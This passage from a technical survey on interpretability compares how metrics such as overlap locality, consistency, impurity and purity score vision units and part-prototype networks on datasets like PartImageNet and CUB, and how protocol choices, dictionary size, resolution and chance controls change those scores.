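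CFM's consistency is also much lower than its overlap locality. In a typical photograph, the best unit for a part has an IoU of about 0.44, but the best single unit across all photographs averages about 0.15. One likely reason is that different units mark the heads of different animals. The score of a unit for dachshund heads would not fall if the unit were inactive on other dogs, but it would fall a lot if the unit were active on one or two patches of each.

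People rated the same model's units much more favourably. Wittenmayer and colleagues showed participants the five photographs that activated a unit most, with its region highlighted, and asked them to rate the regions' consistency from 1 to 5. More than 80% of the ratings were 3 ("somewhat consistent") or higher. The two results are compatible because the consistency score also includes photographs that activate the unit only weakly.

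### When the scores move apart

Wittenmayer and colleagues also changed CFM's design one piece at a time. For these tests they trained every autoencoder on ImageNet instead of a larger collection of captioned images, so the default scores differ a little from those above. The results for PartImageNet include a real case of a dictionary that does well on overlap locality and badly on everything else:

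| Version of CFM | Overlap locality | Consistency | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (12 active units per patch) | 43.4 | 15.4 | 0.338 |
| 6 active units per patch | 39.9 | 16.0 | 0.355 |
| 128 active units per patch | 50.2 | 13.1 | 0.332 |
| L1 autoencoder | 48.0 | 2.8 | 0.688 |
| No guided pooling | 43.2 | 11.8 | 0.219 |

The L1 autoencoder limits activity by penalizing the size of the activations, while the default keeps a fixed average number of active units. The L1 version scores 4.6 points higher on overlap locality, but its impurity is twice as high and its consistency is less than a fifth of the default's. Choosing by overlap locality alone would select the version whose units are the most spread out. The pattern is the same on COCO-Stuff, where the L1 version scores 47.4 on overlap locality against the default's 44.3, but only 2.3 on consistency against the default's 13.2.

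The number of active units per patch has a similar but milder effect. Increasing it from 6 to 128 raises overlap locality by more than 10 points and lowers consistency by about 3, while impurity hardly changes. With more units active, each part has more candidates for its best match, and each unit's region may also be larger. At least some of the gain in locality probably comes from having more units to choose from rather than from better units.

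Guided pooling averages the features of similar patches before they enter the autoencoder. Removing it lowers consistency and leaves overlap locality almost unchanged, but improves impurity from 0.338 to 0.219. Averaging may help a unit respond to the same part in different photographs while also spreading its map across the part's borders. Wittenmayer and colleagues conclude that pooling is essential for tasks that depend on location, and the large drop in segmentation accuracy without it supports their conclusion. If the only concern is whether each map covers only one part, the improvement in impurity is a reason to leave pooling out.

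### Rankings of different models

Pham and colleagues had already found that pureness and IoU gave conflicting rankings when they compared ten methods on Pascal-Part. PIP-Net, a prototype network, had the best pureness (0.330, where lower is better) but the worst IoU (0.062) when built on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. CAVE had the best IoU (0.152) but ranked sixth on pureness (0.636).

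Some of PIP-Net's good pureness may come from how the score treats background. Only 22% of PIP-Net's total map mass fell on labelled parts, compared with 38% for CAVE, and pureness can improve when mass moves off the parts. PIP-Net's low IoU also fits this explanation.

In October 2026, Pardyl and colleagues used PartImageNet to compare DisParQ with six other methods that did not use class labels. They scored at most 16 units per photograph for each method. For PIP-Net and ProtoQuant, both prototype models, they used the versions from the first stage of training, before the models learn to classify. They trained TopK SAE, a sparse autoencoder, with the same limit of 16.

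| Method | Overlap locality | Consistency | Impurity | Segmentation IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 36.4 | 16.3 | 0.385 | 35.9 |
| PIP-Net, stage 1 | 30.5 | 10.2 | 0.376 | 29.0 |
| PatchSAE | 24.7 | 4.4 | 0.455 | 25.0 |
| CFM | 22.9 | 12.4 | 0.378 | 22.7 |
| TopK SAE | 20.6 | 9.8 | 0.462 | 24.8 |
| ProtoQuant, stage 1 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 0.514 | 33.7 |
| MSAE | 18.0 | 8.1 | 0.460 | 20.5 |

CFM's overlap locality is about half its published value because the protocol is different, which a later section examines.

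DisParQ is clearly ahead on overlap locality and consistency, but PIP-Net and CFM both have lower impurity. PIP-Net's impurity is only 0.009 lower than DisParQ's, and the main experiments used a single random seed, so the order of the top three on impurity could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for DisParQ's lead of nearly 6 points on overlap locality. These results suggest that DisParQ's units match whole parts better than PIP-Net's, while the maps of both are about equally concentrated.

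DisParQ's design probably raises its overlap score, which, unlike entropy, depends on how much of a part a region fills. DisParQ assigns every patch to exactly one unit, so its regions cover the whole photograph without overlapping. A region that extends to its neighbour's border is more likely to fill a part than one that marks only the strongest patches.

PatchSAE is third on overlap locality and last on consistency. The gap is wider for PDiscoFormer, which learns parts with the help of class labels and which Pardyl and colleagues list only for reference. Its overlap locality is 34.9, close to DisParQ's, but its consistency is 2.0, lower than that of any other method in the table. In a given photograph, one of its 50 units usually matches a part fairly well, but hardly any unit matches the same part across photographs.

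The last column measures how well a method's units together cover the parts. Pardyl and colleagues assign each unit to the part it mostly covers, then compare the resulting division of the image with the part masks. ProtoQuant ranks second on this score but second to last on overlap locality, which would happen if several of its units divided each part between them. For example, five units that each cover a different fifth of a wing together match it perfectly, but none of them has an IoU above 0.2.

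## Scoring the patches that activate a unit most

Entropy and IoU depend on a unit's whole map. Several scores for birds depend only on where the map is strongest. They come from research on *part-prototype networks*, classifiers whose units compare patches of an image with learned examples. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and Tao (2018) introduced the first of these networks, ProtoPNet, and trained it on CUB with species labels but no part labels. Each of its units is a prototype, and the unit's map shows how similar the prototype is to every patch of a photograph. The highest value in the map is the unit's activation, and a weighted sum of activations gives the score for each species.

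ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for CUB, ten per species. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) lets species share prototypes, which cuts the number to about 495. In a typical photograph, only about four of these prototypes count towards the predicted species.

### PIP-Net purity

Nauta and colleagues wanted to know whether a prototype's best patches all show the same part of a bird. For one unit, the calculation is:

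1. Find the ten photographs in which the unit's activation is highest.
2. Resize each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and place a window of 32 by 32 pixels on the map's peak.
3. For each bird part, compute the fraction of the ten windows that contain its keypoint.
4. Take the largest of these fractions. This is the unit's purity.

The published score is the average over units. It treats the left and right eyes as one part, and does the same for the two wings and the two legs, so CUB's 15 keypoints become 12 parts. *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) explains that the window size comes from earlier networks. Those networks end in a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

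Such a window covers about 2% of the picture, or 71 by 54 pixels in a CUB photograph of 500 by 375 pixels. That area is small next to a wing but can hold most of a small bird's head. A unit can therefore reach a purity of 1 without singling out a part.

Suppose one unit always peaks on the eye, and another peaks on the beak in five photographs, on the forehead in three and on the eye in two. Each window contains all three keypoints if the birds are small, but only the keypoint at its centre if they are larger.

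| Unit's peak | Small birds: windows with beak, forehead, eye | Purity | Large birds: windows with beak, forehead, eye | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the eye | 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 0, 0, 10 | 1 |
| Beak, forehead or eye | 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 5, 3, 2 | 0.5 |

With small birds, the two units get the same perfect score, and you can't tell from the keypoint counts which part the first unit marks. So it helps to publish the fraction for every part, or at least the second-largest one.

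On CUB's test photographs, PIP-Net had an average purity of 0.93 with ConvNeXt, a fairly recent convolutional network, as its backbone, and 0.65 with the older ResNet-50. Also on ResNet backbones, ProtoPNet had 0.46, and two later part-prototype networks, ProtoPool and ProtoTree, had 0.36 and 0.14. Changing PIP-Net's backbone made a bigger difference than changing from ProtoPNet to PIP-Net, so comparing 0.93 with 0.46 would overstate the method's contribution.

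Ten photographs can also be too many. Nauta and colleagues note that some prototypes have fewer than ten good matches, so weaker ones fill the remaining places. A unit that marks the beak in all six photographs where it responds strongly could get a purity of 0.6 if it misses the beak in the other four.

### Consistency and stability

Huang and colleagues published two scores for part-prototype networks in 2022. Their consistency score uses every test photograph of the prototype's own species instead of the best ten. In each one, they centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the map's peak and record which of the 15 keypoints fall inside. If *a*ᵢ is the fraction of the photographs in which the box contains keypoint *i*, then

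a prototype is consistent if its largest *a*ᵢ is at least 0.8

consistency score = percentage of prototypes that are consistent

CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so a prototype usually needs the same keypoint in its box in about 24 of them to count as consistent. One consistent prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo had the head in its box in 97% of photographs. Another prototype for the same species moved between the wing, belly and feet.

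This consistency score differs from Wittenmayer and colleagues' consistency score, which is an average IoU. It also combines units differently from purity, because it is the percentage of prototypes that reach 0.8. A network whose prototypes all reached 0.79 would score 0% despite a good average. A network in which half the prototypes reached 0.8 and the rest marked nothing would score 50%.

The box has five times the area of PIP-Net's window, so it is even more likely to contain several parts of the head. The formula also divides by all of the species' photographs, so a part hidden in more than a fifth of them can never make a prototype consistent. A prototype that marks the visible eye might count as consistent only because of the nearby forehead keypoint, since neither the left eye nor the right eye is visible often enough.

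ProtoPNet's consistency score was between 15.1% and 31.6% on five backbones, so most of its prototypes failed. Huang and colleagues' model, which they designed to keep each prototype on the same part, scored between 56.5% and 72.0%.

The stability score measures whether small changes to the pixels move a prototype to another part. It is computed by adding random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, then finding the box again. The score is the fraction of photographs in which the new box contains exactly the same keypoints as the old one, averaged over prototypes. ProtoPNet scored between 53.8% and 60.4%.

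The test requires exactly the same keypoints, so it is stricter on the head than on the belly. A shift of a few pixels on the head can bring the crown into the box or push the throat out, but on the belly it may change nothing. A prototype that always marks empty sky gets a perfect stability score, because its box contains no keypoints before or after the noise. The stability score is therefore informative mainly for prototypes that also pass the consistency test.

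### The same scores on FunnyBirds

All of these scores rely on keypoints, so they have to use a box of some fixed size. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) avoided this by adapting Huang and colleagues' two scores to FunnyBirds, whose masks show exactly where each part is. They test whether a prototype keeps to one of five parts (beak, eye, foot, tail or wing) and whether it stays on that part when they add noise.

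Their own model, ProtoFM, had a consistency of 0.65 and a stability of 0.99. Its prototypes therefore hardly moved under noise, but many still marked different parts in different photographs. PIP-Net was more consistent than ProtoFM. ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer, often assigned a single prototype to several parts.

Huang and colleagues found that more accurate part-prototype networks were generally more consistent too, but accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring consistency directly. On FunnyBirds, when Turbé and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that ties prototypes to the backbone's features, consistency fell from 0.65 to 0.37, while accuracy went from 95.8% to 96.0%.

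These numbers are not comparable with the percentages from CUB, because the birds are simpler and the test uses five part labels instead of 15.

### Pattern purity

People can find a prototype inconsistent even when its purity is high. Michalski and colleagues used a program to select ten PIP-Net prototypes whose strongest patches fell into clearly different groups. On CUB, the ten prototypes had an average purity of 0.84, yet participants in the user study judged 91.7% of the prototypes they saw to be inconsistent. Some prototypes mixed throats and heads of different colours. Such patches can easily contain the same keypoint, so purity stays high.

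For FunnyBirds, Michalski and colleagues defined a stricter score, *pattern purity*. They list the parts visible in each of a prototype's ten strongest patches and count the distinct combinations. With *k* combinations,

pattern purity = 1/*k*

The table compares it with ordinary purity, using the part masks for both:

| Parts in the ten patches | Purity | Pattern purity |
|---|---|---|
| Leg in all ten | 1 | 1 |
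| Leg in nine, leg and wing in one | 1 | 0.5 |
| Leg in five, leg and wing in five | 1 | 0.5 |
| Leg and wing in all ten | 1 | 1 |
| Leg in eight, wing in one, tail in one | 0.8 | 0.33 |

Pattern purity also reflects what else is in the patch. The third unit has perfect purity because every patch contains a leg, but half of its patches also contain a wing, which lowers its pattern purity to 0.5. The fourth unit gets a perfect score even though it covers two parts, because it always covers the same two. In one example, Michalski and colleagues split a prototype into one for a leg and one for a red wing together with a leg, and count both as consistent.

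Because the score doesn't depend on how often each combination occurs, a single odd patch worsens it as much as five with the same odd combination. This could be a problem with exact masks, since a patch that includes the corner of a neighbouring part would count as a new combination. When selecting prototypes to split, Michalski and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring at least two combinations with at least two patches each. The second unit in the table would not qualify, but the third would.

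Another option is to compute the entropy of the combinations and divide 1 by its exponential. The second unit would then score 0.72 and the third would stay at 0.5.

### Purity on CUB under one protocol

Pardyl and colleagues measured purity on CUB for the seven methods they had compared on PartImageNet, again using at most 16 units per photograph. They also trained a simple regression to predict the bird's keypoints from the centre and total mass of each unit's map. The keypoint error is the regression's average error as a percentage of the photograph's side length, so lower is better.

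| Method | Purity (%) | Keypoint error |
|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 54.5 | 9.36 |
| PIP-Net, stage 1 | 37.3 | 9.87 |
| ProtoQuant, stage 1 | 24.6 | 11.59 |
| CFM | 16.1 | 12.84 |
| MSAE | 15.1 | 12.21 |
| TopK SAE | 8.7 | 10.92 |
| PatchSAE | 6.9 | 19.12 |

DisParQ's lead of 17 points is large, and its purity also exceeds the 47.0 that PIP-Net reaches after training with species labels. However, the way the protocol breaks ties probably helps DisParQ. Since each patch belongs to just one DisParQ unit, many patches in a region can share the map's highest value. Pardyl and colleagues then place the window on the tied patch nearest the centre of the tied area. CUB's annotators clicked on the centre of each part, so when a region fills a part, the window will often be right on the keypoint. Other methods' maps usually have a single strongest patch, which may lie at the part's edge.

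The lowest scores are no better than chance. A randomly placed window contains a given keypoint about 2% of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten random windows contains it is about 19%. With 12 parts, at least one part will usually appear in a tenth or more of the windows. Random windows would therefore get a purity of roughly 10%, higher than both TopK SAE and PatchSAE.

Some of PatchSAE's 49,152 units could still mark bird parts despite the low average. The average includes every unit that is active in at least one photograph, so units for leaves or water lower it. If 10% of the units had a purity of 60% and the rest had 1%, the average would be 6.9%. A histogram of purity over units would show whether a few units have high purity.

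TopK SAE also does much better on keypoint error, where it ranks third. Its maps contain a fair amount of information about where the parts are, even though their peaks rarely land on a keypoint. If a unit always peaks 20 pixels below the eye, the regression can correct for the offset, but each of those windows counts as a miss when computing purity.

Pardyl and colleagues also changed the calculation of each part's fraction to use only the photographs in which the part is visible. This avoids penalising a leg unit for photographs where branches hide the legs, but it can leave very few photographs. If the legs are visible in only one of the ten photographs and that photograph's window contains them, the fraction for legs is 1, and so is the unit's purity, regardless of the other nine windows. Requiring a part to be visible in at least five of the photographs would prevent this.

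Purity values for the same method can differ widely between papers. In 2023, Nauta and colleagues reported a purity of 93% for PIP-Net after full training, but in 2026 Pardyl and colleagues reported 47.0%. Nauta and colleagues trained the backbone along with the prototypes and averaged only over prototypes that had a weight for at least one species. Pardyl and colleagues used a frozen DINOv2 backbone and averaged over all active units. Either change could lower the score a lot, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

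Sometimes a single table compares scores for different sets of prototypes. Michalski and colleagues list PIP-Net at 0.84 next to ProtoPNet at 0.44, but the first score is for their ten selected prototypes and the second is for all of ProtoPNet's.

Two more settings are worth checking before comparing published scores:

- **The number of prototypes.** *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 points above earlier models on four backbones, using three prototypes per species. Huang and colleagues' model has ten. The 2024 paper adds that its lead grows with more prototypes, so the score depends on this choice.
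- **Cropping.** *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) notes which models crop each photograph to the bird's bounding box. Cropping enlarges the bird in the frame, so a window of fixed size covers less of it.

### What the peak leaves out

The three units below show how peak-based scores can disagree with entropy. Assume that each unit responds to one species with 30 test photographs, that left and right parts share a label, and that no other keypoints fall inside the windows.

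| Unit's map | Purity | Consistent under Huang's test? | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost even over all 12 parts, with a slight peak on the beak | 1 | Yes | 2.48 |
| Exactly one wing, with its peak 30 pixels from the wing's keypoint | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Beak in the ten strongest photographs, tail in the other 20 | 1 | No | 0.64 |

The first unit's map covers the whole bird, but the map's extent affects neither peak-based score. The second unit's map covers one large part perfectly, but the unit gets the worst possible purity because PIP-Net's window reaches only 16 pixels from the peak. It passes Huang and colleagues' test because their box reaches 36 pixels from the peak.

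The third unit has perfect purity because its weaker activations don't count. Nauta and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test on PartImageNet by using every patch where a prototype's presence score was above 0.5. They counted a patch as showing a part if it overlapped the part's mask at all, and the average purity was 92%. That score is easier to reach than 92% on CUB, because PartImageNet's heads and bodies are large and a patch only has to touch them.

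There is a good argument for scoring only the peak of a part-prototype network's map, because the prediction uses only the map's highest value. That value may still depend on pixels outside the window, since *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) shows that editing one region of an image can change which prototypes respond most strongly elsewhere.

The argument is much weaker for sparse autoencoders. When Pardyl and colleagues tested how well these units support classification, they averaged over all patches, so the weaker activations contributed too. For such units, reporting the fraction of the map's mass inside the window alongside purity would be useful. This fraction would be close to one for a unit confined to the beak, but small for the first unit in the table.

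## Finding out what else moves the score

The released CFM units have an overlap locality of 44.3 in one paper and 22.9 in another. The units are identical, so the whole difference comes from how they were scored.

### One dictionary under two protocols

Wittenmayer and colleagues kept every active unit, cropped each photograph to its centre, and used a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Pardyl and colleagues kept only the 16 strongest units in each photograph, resized the whole image, and used a grid of 28 by 28 cells. When Pardyl and colleagues checked the code under the original protocol, they nearly matched the published impurity and also got 44.3, so a programming difference is unlikely to explain the drop.

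Most of the drop comes from the limit of 16 units. With the whole photograph and the finer grid but no limit, the score is 41.7. The limit accounts for 18.8 of the 21.4 points, and the framing and grid together account for the other 2.6. The published results don't separate the framing from the grid. Applying the limit first might also change these amounts a little.

A photograph has about 85 active CFM units on average, so a limit of 16 discards most of the candidates for each part's best match. The table shows how the score changes as the limit rises. The MSAE columns all come from one dictionary of 6,144 units, and only the limit changes from row to row.

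| Units kept per photograph | CFM overlap locality | MSAE overlap locality | MSAE consistency | MSAE impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22.9 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 0.470 |
| 32 | 29.9 | 20.9 | 9.8 | 0.446 |
| 64 | 38.8 | 24.3 | 11.9 | 0.416 |
| 128 | 41.7 | 27.2 | 13.5 | 0.387 |

The limit even changes which method comes first. DisParQ scores 36.4 with its 16 units, which is 13.5 points above CFM under the same limit but 5.3 points below CFM without one. Using the limit is reasonable because a person can look through 16 maps but hardly 85, and because a larger pool has more chances of a lucky match. Leaving it out is also reasonable because CFM, unlike DisParQ, was not trained to describe a photograph with 16 units. It seems best to publish the score at several limits, as in the table.

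Impurity doesn't always improve with a higher limit. In a second MSAE dictionary, trained with a different weighting of its loss, impurity rose from 0.441 at a limit of 16 units to 0.455 at 128, while overlap locality rose from 16.5 to 24.5.

The consistency score is also ambiguous about which photographs to average over. The written formula of Wittenmayer and colleagues skips photographs in which the unit is inactive. Pardyl and colleagues followed the released code and describe each unit's average IoU as covering every photograph in which either the unit or the part is present. Suppose a unit marks dachshund heads with an IoU of 0.6 in 10 photographs and is inactive in 90 others that show heads. Its consistency for heads is 0.6 under the written formula and 0.06 under Pardyl and colleagues' description.

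The code reproduces the published 15.3, so the published figures probably use the "either" rule. If so, specialised units lower CFM's consistency even when they are inactive on other animals. Low consistency may then mean that the units are specialised, rather than that they switch between parts.

### Dictionary size

Changing the number of units means training new ones, so here the units do change. But a better score still need not mean better units. Pardyl and colleagues trained DisParQ with four dictionary sizes, once each:

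| Units in the dictionary | Foreground purity | Consistency | Overlap locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 81.5 | 16.3 | 36.4 |
| 2,048 | 84.1 | 11.4 | 35.1 |
| 4,096 | 85.0 | 7.5 | 34.2 |
| 8,192 | 85.5 | 5.8 | 33.1 |

From the smallest dictionary to the largest, foreground purity rises by 4.05 points, while consistency falls by 10.47 and overlap locality by 3.23.

*Foreground purity* is the share of labelled grid cells that carry the part label their unit covers most often across the dataset. It is a different measure from the purity of a unit's strongest patches. If a unit covers 60 head cells and 40 body cells, its purity is 60%. Splitting it into a dog unit, with 50 head cells and 10 body cells, and a cat unit, with 10 head cells and 30 body cells, raises purity to 80%, because the most common labels now account for 50 + 30 = 80 of the 100 cells.

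Splitting a unit can't lower foreground purity, because each new unit can at worst keep the old unit's label. Even a meaningless split tends to raise it. Suppose a unit covers two parts equally, so its purity is 50%. If we divide its cells at random among many units of three cells each, a quarter of the new units will cover a single part, and the rest will have two cells from one part and one from the other. The average purity is then ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 75%. With one cell per unit, it would be 100%.

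Splitting has the opposite effect on consistency. Suppose one unit marks heads in 80 photographs with an IoU of 0.4, and eight units then replace it, each marking ten of those photographs with the same maps as before. Under the "either" rule, consistency falls from 0.4 to 0.05. So the large fall in DisParQ's consistency doesn't show that its maps got worse.

Overlap locality would stay at 0.4 in this example, since every head still has a matching unit. In the experiment it fell by 3.23 points at 8,192 units, which suggests that the larger dictionaries also divided some parts within a photograph. Each size had only one training run. In another experiment on DisParQ, the standard deviation of overlap locality between runs was about 0.7, so the fall at 8,192 units is probably real, but the fall of 1.23 points at 2,048 units is less certain.

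Size affects other dictionaries differently. When PatchSAE grows from 1,024 to 49,152 units, foreground purity rises from 65.7 to 76.2 and consistency falls from 9.0 to 4.4, as expected from splitting, but overlap locality also rises, from 21.5 to 24.7. MSAE's scores change little between 1,024 and 24,576 units, and its consistency even rises slightly, from 6.8 to 7.9. Wittenmayer and colleagues likewise describe CFM's scores as highly stable between about 4,000 and 16,000 units.

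CFM and MSAE both use nested training, in which the first few units must reconstruct the features on their own before the others add detail. This may preserve a general "head" unit no matter how many specialised units the dictionary gains.

### Resolution

DINOv2, the model under DisParQ, produces a grid of 16 by 16 patches. DisParQ normally enlarges this to 32 by 32 with AnyUp, a program that uses the photograph itself to sharpen the borders. Pardyl and colleagues compared this with plain interpolation and with the original grid, training three models for each version:

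| Version | Foreground purity | Overlap locality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyUp, 32 by 32 | 77.1 | 34.7 | 14.9 |
| Plain interpolation, 32 by 32 | 79.1 | 33.2 | 15.1 |
| No enlargement, 16 by 16 | 70.5 | 34.5 | 15.5 |

No version is best on all three scores. Without enlargement, foreground purity drops by 6.6 points, while the other two scores barely change. One likely reason is that purity counts whole cells, and a cell on the coarse grid is more likely to contain the border between two parts. Plain interpolation gives the best purity and the worst overlap locality, although its grid has as many cells as AnyUp's.

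Because every version has newly trained units, this experiment doesn't show how much resolution alone changes a score. The best test would use the same maps on several grids. Pardyl and colleagues did this with PDiscoFormer in a retrieval test. The test takes a labelled part in one photograph, finds the region with the most similar mix of units in another, and checks whether the part labels match. Moving the maps from a 16 by 16 grid to a 32 by 32 grid lowered the success rate from 49.3% to 45.8% for the model with 16 parts and left it at 71.8% for the model with 50.

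For small parts, resolution can matter much more. Suppose a bird's foot is 7 by 7 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. On a 16 by 16 grid, each cell is 14 pixels wide, so even a one-cell region covers 196 pixels. The IoU is at most 49/196 = 0.25. If the rest of the cell is background and background counts as a label, the entropy is 0.56. On a 32 by 32 grid, a cell that lines up with the foot would have an IoU of 1 and an entropy of 0.

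### Part sizes and merged labels

A *uniform map* has the same value at every pixel, so it contains no information about any part, and its scores depend only on the sizes of the parts. If an animal's body takes up 24% of a photograph, its head 6%, its feet 3% and its tail 2%, the body gets 69% of the map's mass on labelled parts. The entropy over the four parts is 0.94, or 2.5 effective parts, although the map covers all four completely. Someone who looked only at the largest share might call this a "body" unit.

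If a snake's body makes up 95% of the labelled area and its head 5%, the uniform map has an entropy of 0.20, or 1.2 effective parts, which would look like excellent locality. Qi and colleagues added their distance weights because large parts had this advantage on birds, but mask-based scores usually have no such correction.

The choice of labels can also change which of two units scores higher. Suppose one unit has 40% of its mass on a bird's left leg, 40% on the right leg and 20% on the belly, and another has 70% on the beak and 30% on the throat.

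| Unit | Left and right separate | Left and right merged |
|---|---|---|
| Legs and belly | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| Beak and throat | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Merging the labels makes the leg unit score as more local and the beak unit as less local. Merged labels make more sense if the aim is to name the kind of part, because a person would probably call the leg unit "legs".

Merging labels never raises entropy, so a lower score alone doesn't justify merging left and right labels. As a control, one can merge the same number of unrelated pairs, such as the breast with the tail. If the average entropy falls as much, the drop comes from the shorter list of labels and not from treating left and right as the same part.

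### Choosing settings and units

Researchers who try many settings and report the best one usually get a score that is slightly too high, since some of its advantage is luck. Pardyl and colleagues state that they chose the settings of PatchSAE, MSAE and TopK SAE this way, using the same validation labels as for the reported scores. This helps DisParQ's competitors, so it doesn't explain DisParQ's lead. But DisParQ's default of 16 units from a dictionary of 1,024 also has the highest consistency among 20 combinations on the same photographs. Scoring the chosen settings again on PartImageNet's separate test photographs would show how much of each result was luck.

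They chose each sparse autoencoder by its average rank over ten scores, including classification accuracy, so a setting can rank best overall but do badly on the score of interest. For example, PatchSAE ranks last on consistency in their main comparison, but its version with 1,024 units would have ranked fifth of seven.

PIP-Net has 768 prototypes in the same comparison. With 1,024, as many as DisParQ, its overlap locality rises to 32.8, and DisParQ's lead falls from 5.9 points to 3.6.

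Taking the best of many units produces a similar bias within a single dictionary. Suppose 1,000 units all have a true average IoU of 0.10 with the beak, and the limited number of photographs adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured score will be about 0.165 on average, but the unit that achieved it will score about 0.10 on new photographs. Choosing the best unit for each part on half of the photographs and computing its score on the other half avoids this bias.

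Some scores average only over units that are active often enough, so the protocol also determines which units are included. If 200 units have an entropy of 0.2 and 800 more diffuse units have 0.8, the average is 0.68. If a limit on units per photograph makes 600 of the diffuse units inactive, the average falls to 0.50, although the entropy of the remaining units hasn't changed. Anyone who reports such an average should also give the number of units in it.

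### Controls to run

The uniform map is the easiest control, and one can compute its score from the part masks alone. It shows how good a score part sizes can produce by themselves. But most units' maps are much more compact, so a second control should match their size.

A *centred blob* is a map with the size and blur of a typical unit's map, always placed in the middle of the photograph. Photographers tend to put the animal there, so the blob will often fall on its body. If a unit scores no better than the blob, its score may only reflect where objects usually are.

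Placing the blob at random positions on the object is also useful. Suppose the object is a square 100 pixels wide, divided into four equal square parts, and the blob is a square 20 pixels wide. The blob's left edge can be anywhere from 0 to 80. The blob crosses the vertical border between parts only when that edge is between 30 and 50, which happens 25% of the time. The same holds for the horizontal border, so the blob stays within one part 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the time and has an entropy of 0 in those photographs. A low per-image entropy may therefore reflect little more than the map's small size. Pooling many photographs reveals that the blob's position is random, because its pooled entropy approaches ln 4.

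Another control scores the unit's real map against the part masks of a different photograph. This preserves the map's shape and usual position but breaks its connection with the parts. Ideally, the other photograph shows the same kind of animal. Otherwise, a unit could beat the control just by responding to birds and not to cars.

Swapped masks can also show whether a higher limit on units per photograph produces better matches or only more chance matches. If overlap locality rises as much with swapped masks as with the correct ones, the gain is due to chance.

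Pardyl and colleagues include a related baseline based on principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a photograph's patches differ. They compute 16 components separately for each photograph and assign each patch to the component that is strongest there. Component 3 in one photograph is therefore unrelated to component 3 in the next. As expected, the baseline's consistency is only 1.3, but its overlap locality is 19.3, which is higher than the scores of MSAE and ProtoQuant and close to TopK SAE's. Its impurity of about 0.33 is better than that of every method in the main comparison, partly because it leaves out patches classified as background.

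So grouping each photograph's patches separately is enough to get an overlap locality of 19 and a very good impurity, even when no unit represents the same thing across photographs. DisParQ's overlap locality of 36.4 is far above that.

Each score also needs an interval showing how much it depends on the choice of photographs. One can resample the dataset's photographs 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recompute the score each time. The middle 95% of those scores is the interval. Resampling the units in the same way shows how much an average depends on a few of them. A comparison of two methods should use the same resampled photographs for both and give an interval for the difference, because a hard photograph will often lower both scores.

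Overlap locality on PartImageNet gives each of the 40 part labels equal weight, so rare parts need particular care. If a label appears in only 5 photographs and its IoU has a standard deviation of 0.25, its average is uncertain by about 0.11, which alone makes the overall score uncertain by 0.28 percentage points. With 200 photographs, that uncertainty would fall to 0.04 percentage points.

### Scores relative to chance

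Once a control has given a chance level, one can rescale the score so that chance is 0 and a perfect result is 1:

relative score = (score − chance) ÷ (perfect score − chance)

The adjusted Rand index, a standard measure of agreement between two groupings, has this form. For entropy, where a perfect score is 0, the formula becomes 1 − (entropy ÷ chance entropy). A unit with an entropy of 0.50 on the four-part animal has a relative score of 1 − 0.50/0.94 = 0.47 against the uniform map. One with an entropy of 0.15 on the snake has a relative score of 1 − 0.15/0.20 = 0.25. The snake unit has the lower entropy but improves less on the uniform map. When the chance entropy is close to 0, as in a photograph where little besides a body is labelled, the relative score is unstable and it's better to leave the photograph out.

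The same formula changes how the CUB results look. The table uses the rough chance level of 10% for random windows for purity. It uses 15.50 for keypoint error, which Pardyl and colleagues got by always predicting each keypoint's average position.

| Method | Purity (%) | Relative purity | Keypoint error | Relative keypoint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 54.5 | 0.49 | 9.36 | 0.40 |
| PIP-Net, stage 1 | 37.3 | 0.30 | 9.87 | 0.36 |
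| ProtoQuant, stage 1 | 24.6 | 0.16 | 11.59 | 0.25 |
| CFM | 16.1 | 0.07 | 12.84 | 0.17 |
| MSAE | 15.1 | 0.06 | 12.21 | 0.21 |
| TopK SAE | 8.7 | −0.01 | 10.92 | 0.30 |
| PatchSAE | 6.9 | −0.03 | 19.12 | −0.23 |

PatchSAE's maps predict the keypoints less accurately than the keypoints' average positions do, which is hard to see from its error of 19.12 alone. CFM and MSAE score only slightly above chance on purity, so their ranking on it means very little.

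Random choice can be too easy a baseline. In the retrieval test on PartImageNet, it finds the right part 4.6% of the time. Pardyl and colleagues also tried a ranking that uses the part labels only to put regions from the same kind of object first, in random order. This ranking separates birds from cars but not wings from feet, yet it finds the right part 43.9% of the time. DisParQ reaches 79.7%. MSAE reaches 41.2%, which is about nine times the random rate but lower than the rate from ranking by kind of object alone.

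## Checking that the map reflects the unit

All the scores so far measure where the attribution map's mass lies, which shows what the unit responds to only if the map is accurate. A unit with a compact blob on the beak gets a good score even if its value depends on the whole bird. A better score of the map wouldn't reveal this, so you have to change the photograph or the network and check whether the unit's value changes as the map implies.

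### How information about the wing reaches the beak

A vision transformer begins with one vector per patch, computed only from that patch's pixels. Each layer then updates every vector by adding a weighted average of vectors from all the patches. The weights depend on what the patches contain and are not restricted to neighbouring patches.

Suppose one entry of these vectors stands for red. It is 0 at the beak and 5 at the wing, and the beak patch puts 20% of its weight on the wing. If we ignore the other transformations in the layer, the entry at the beak becomes 0.2 × 5 = 1. A later unit that requires both this entry and the signs of a beak will be active only at the beak. Its activation map will be a single spot there, even though the unit would have been inactive if the wing had been brown.

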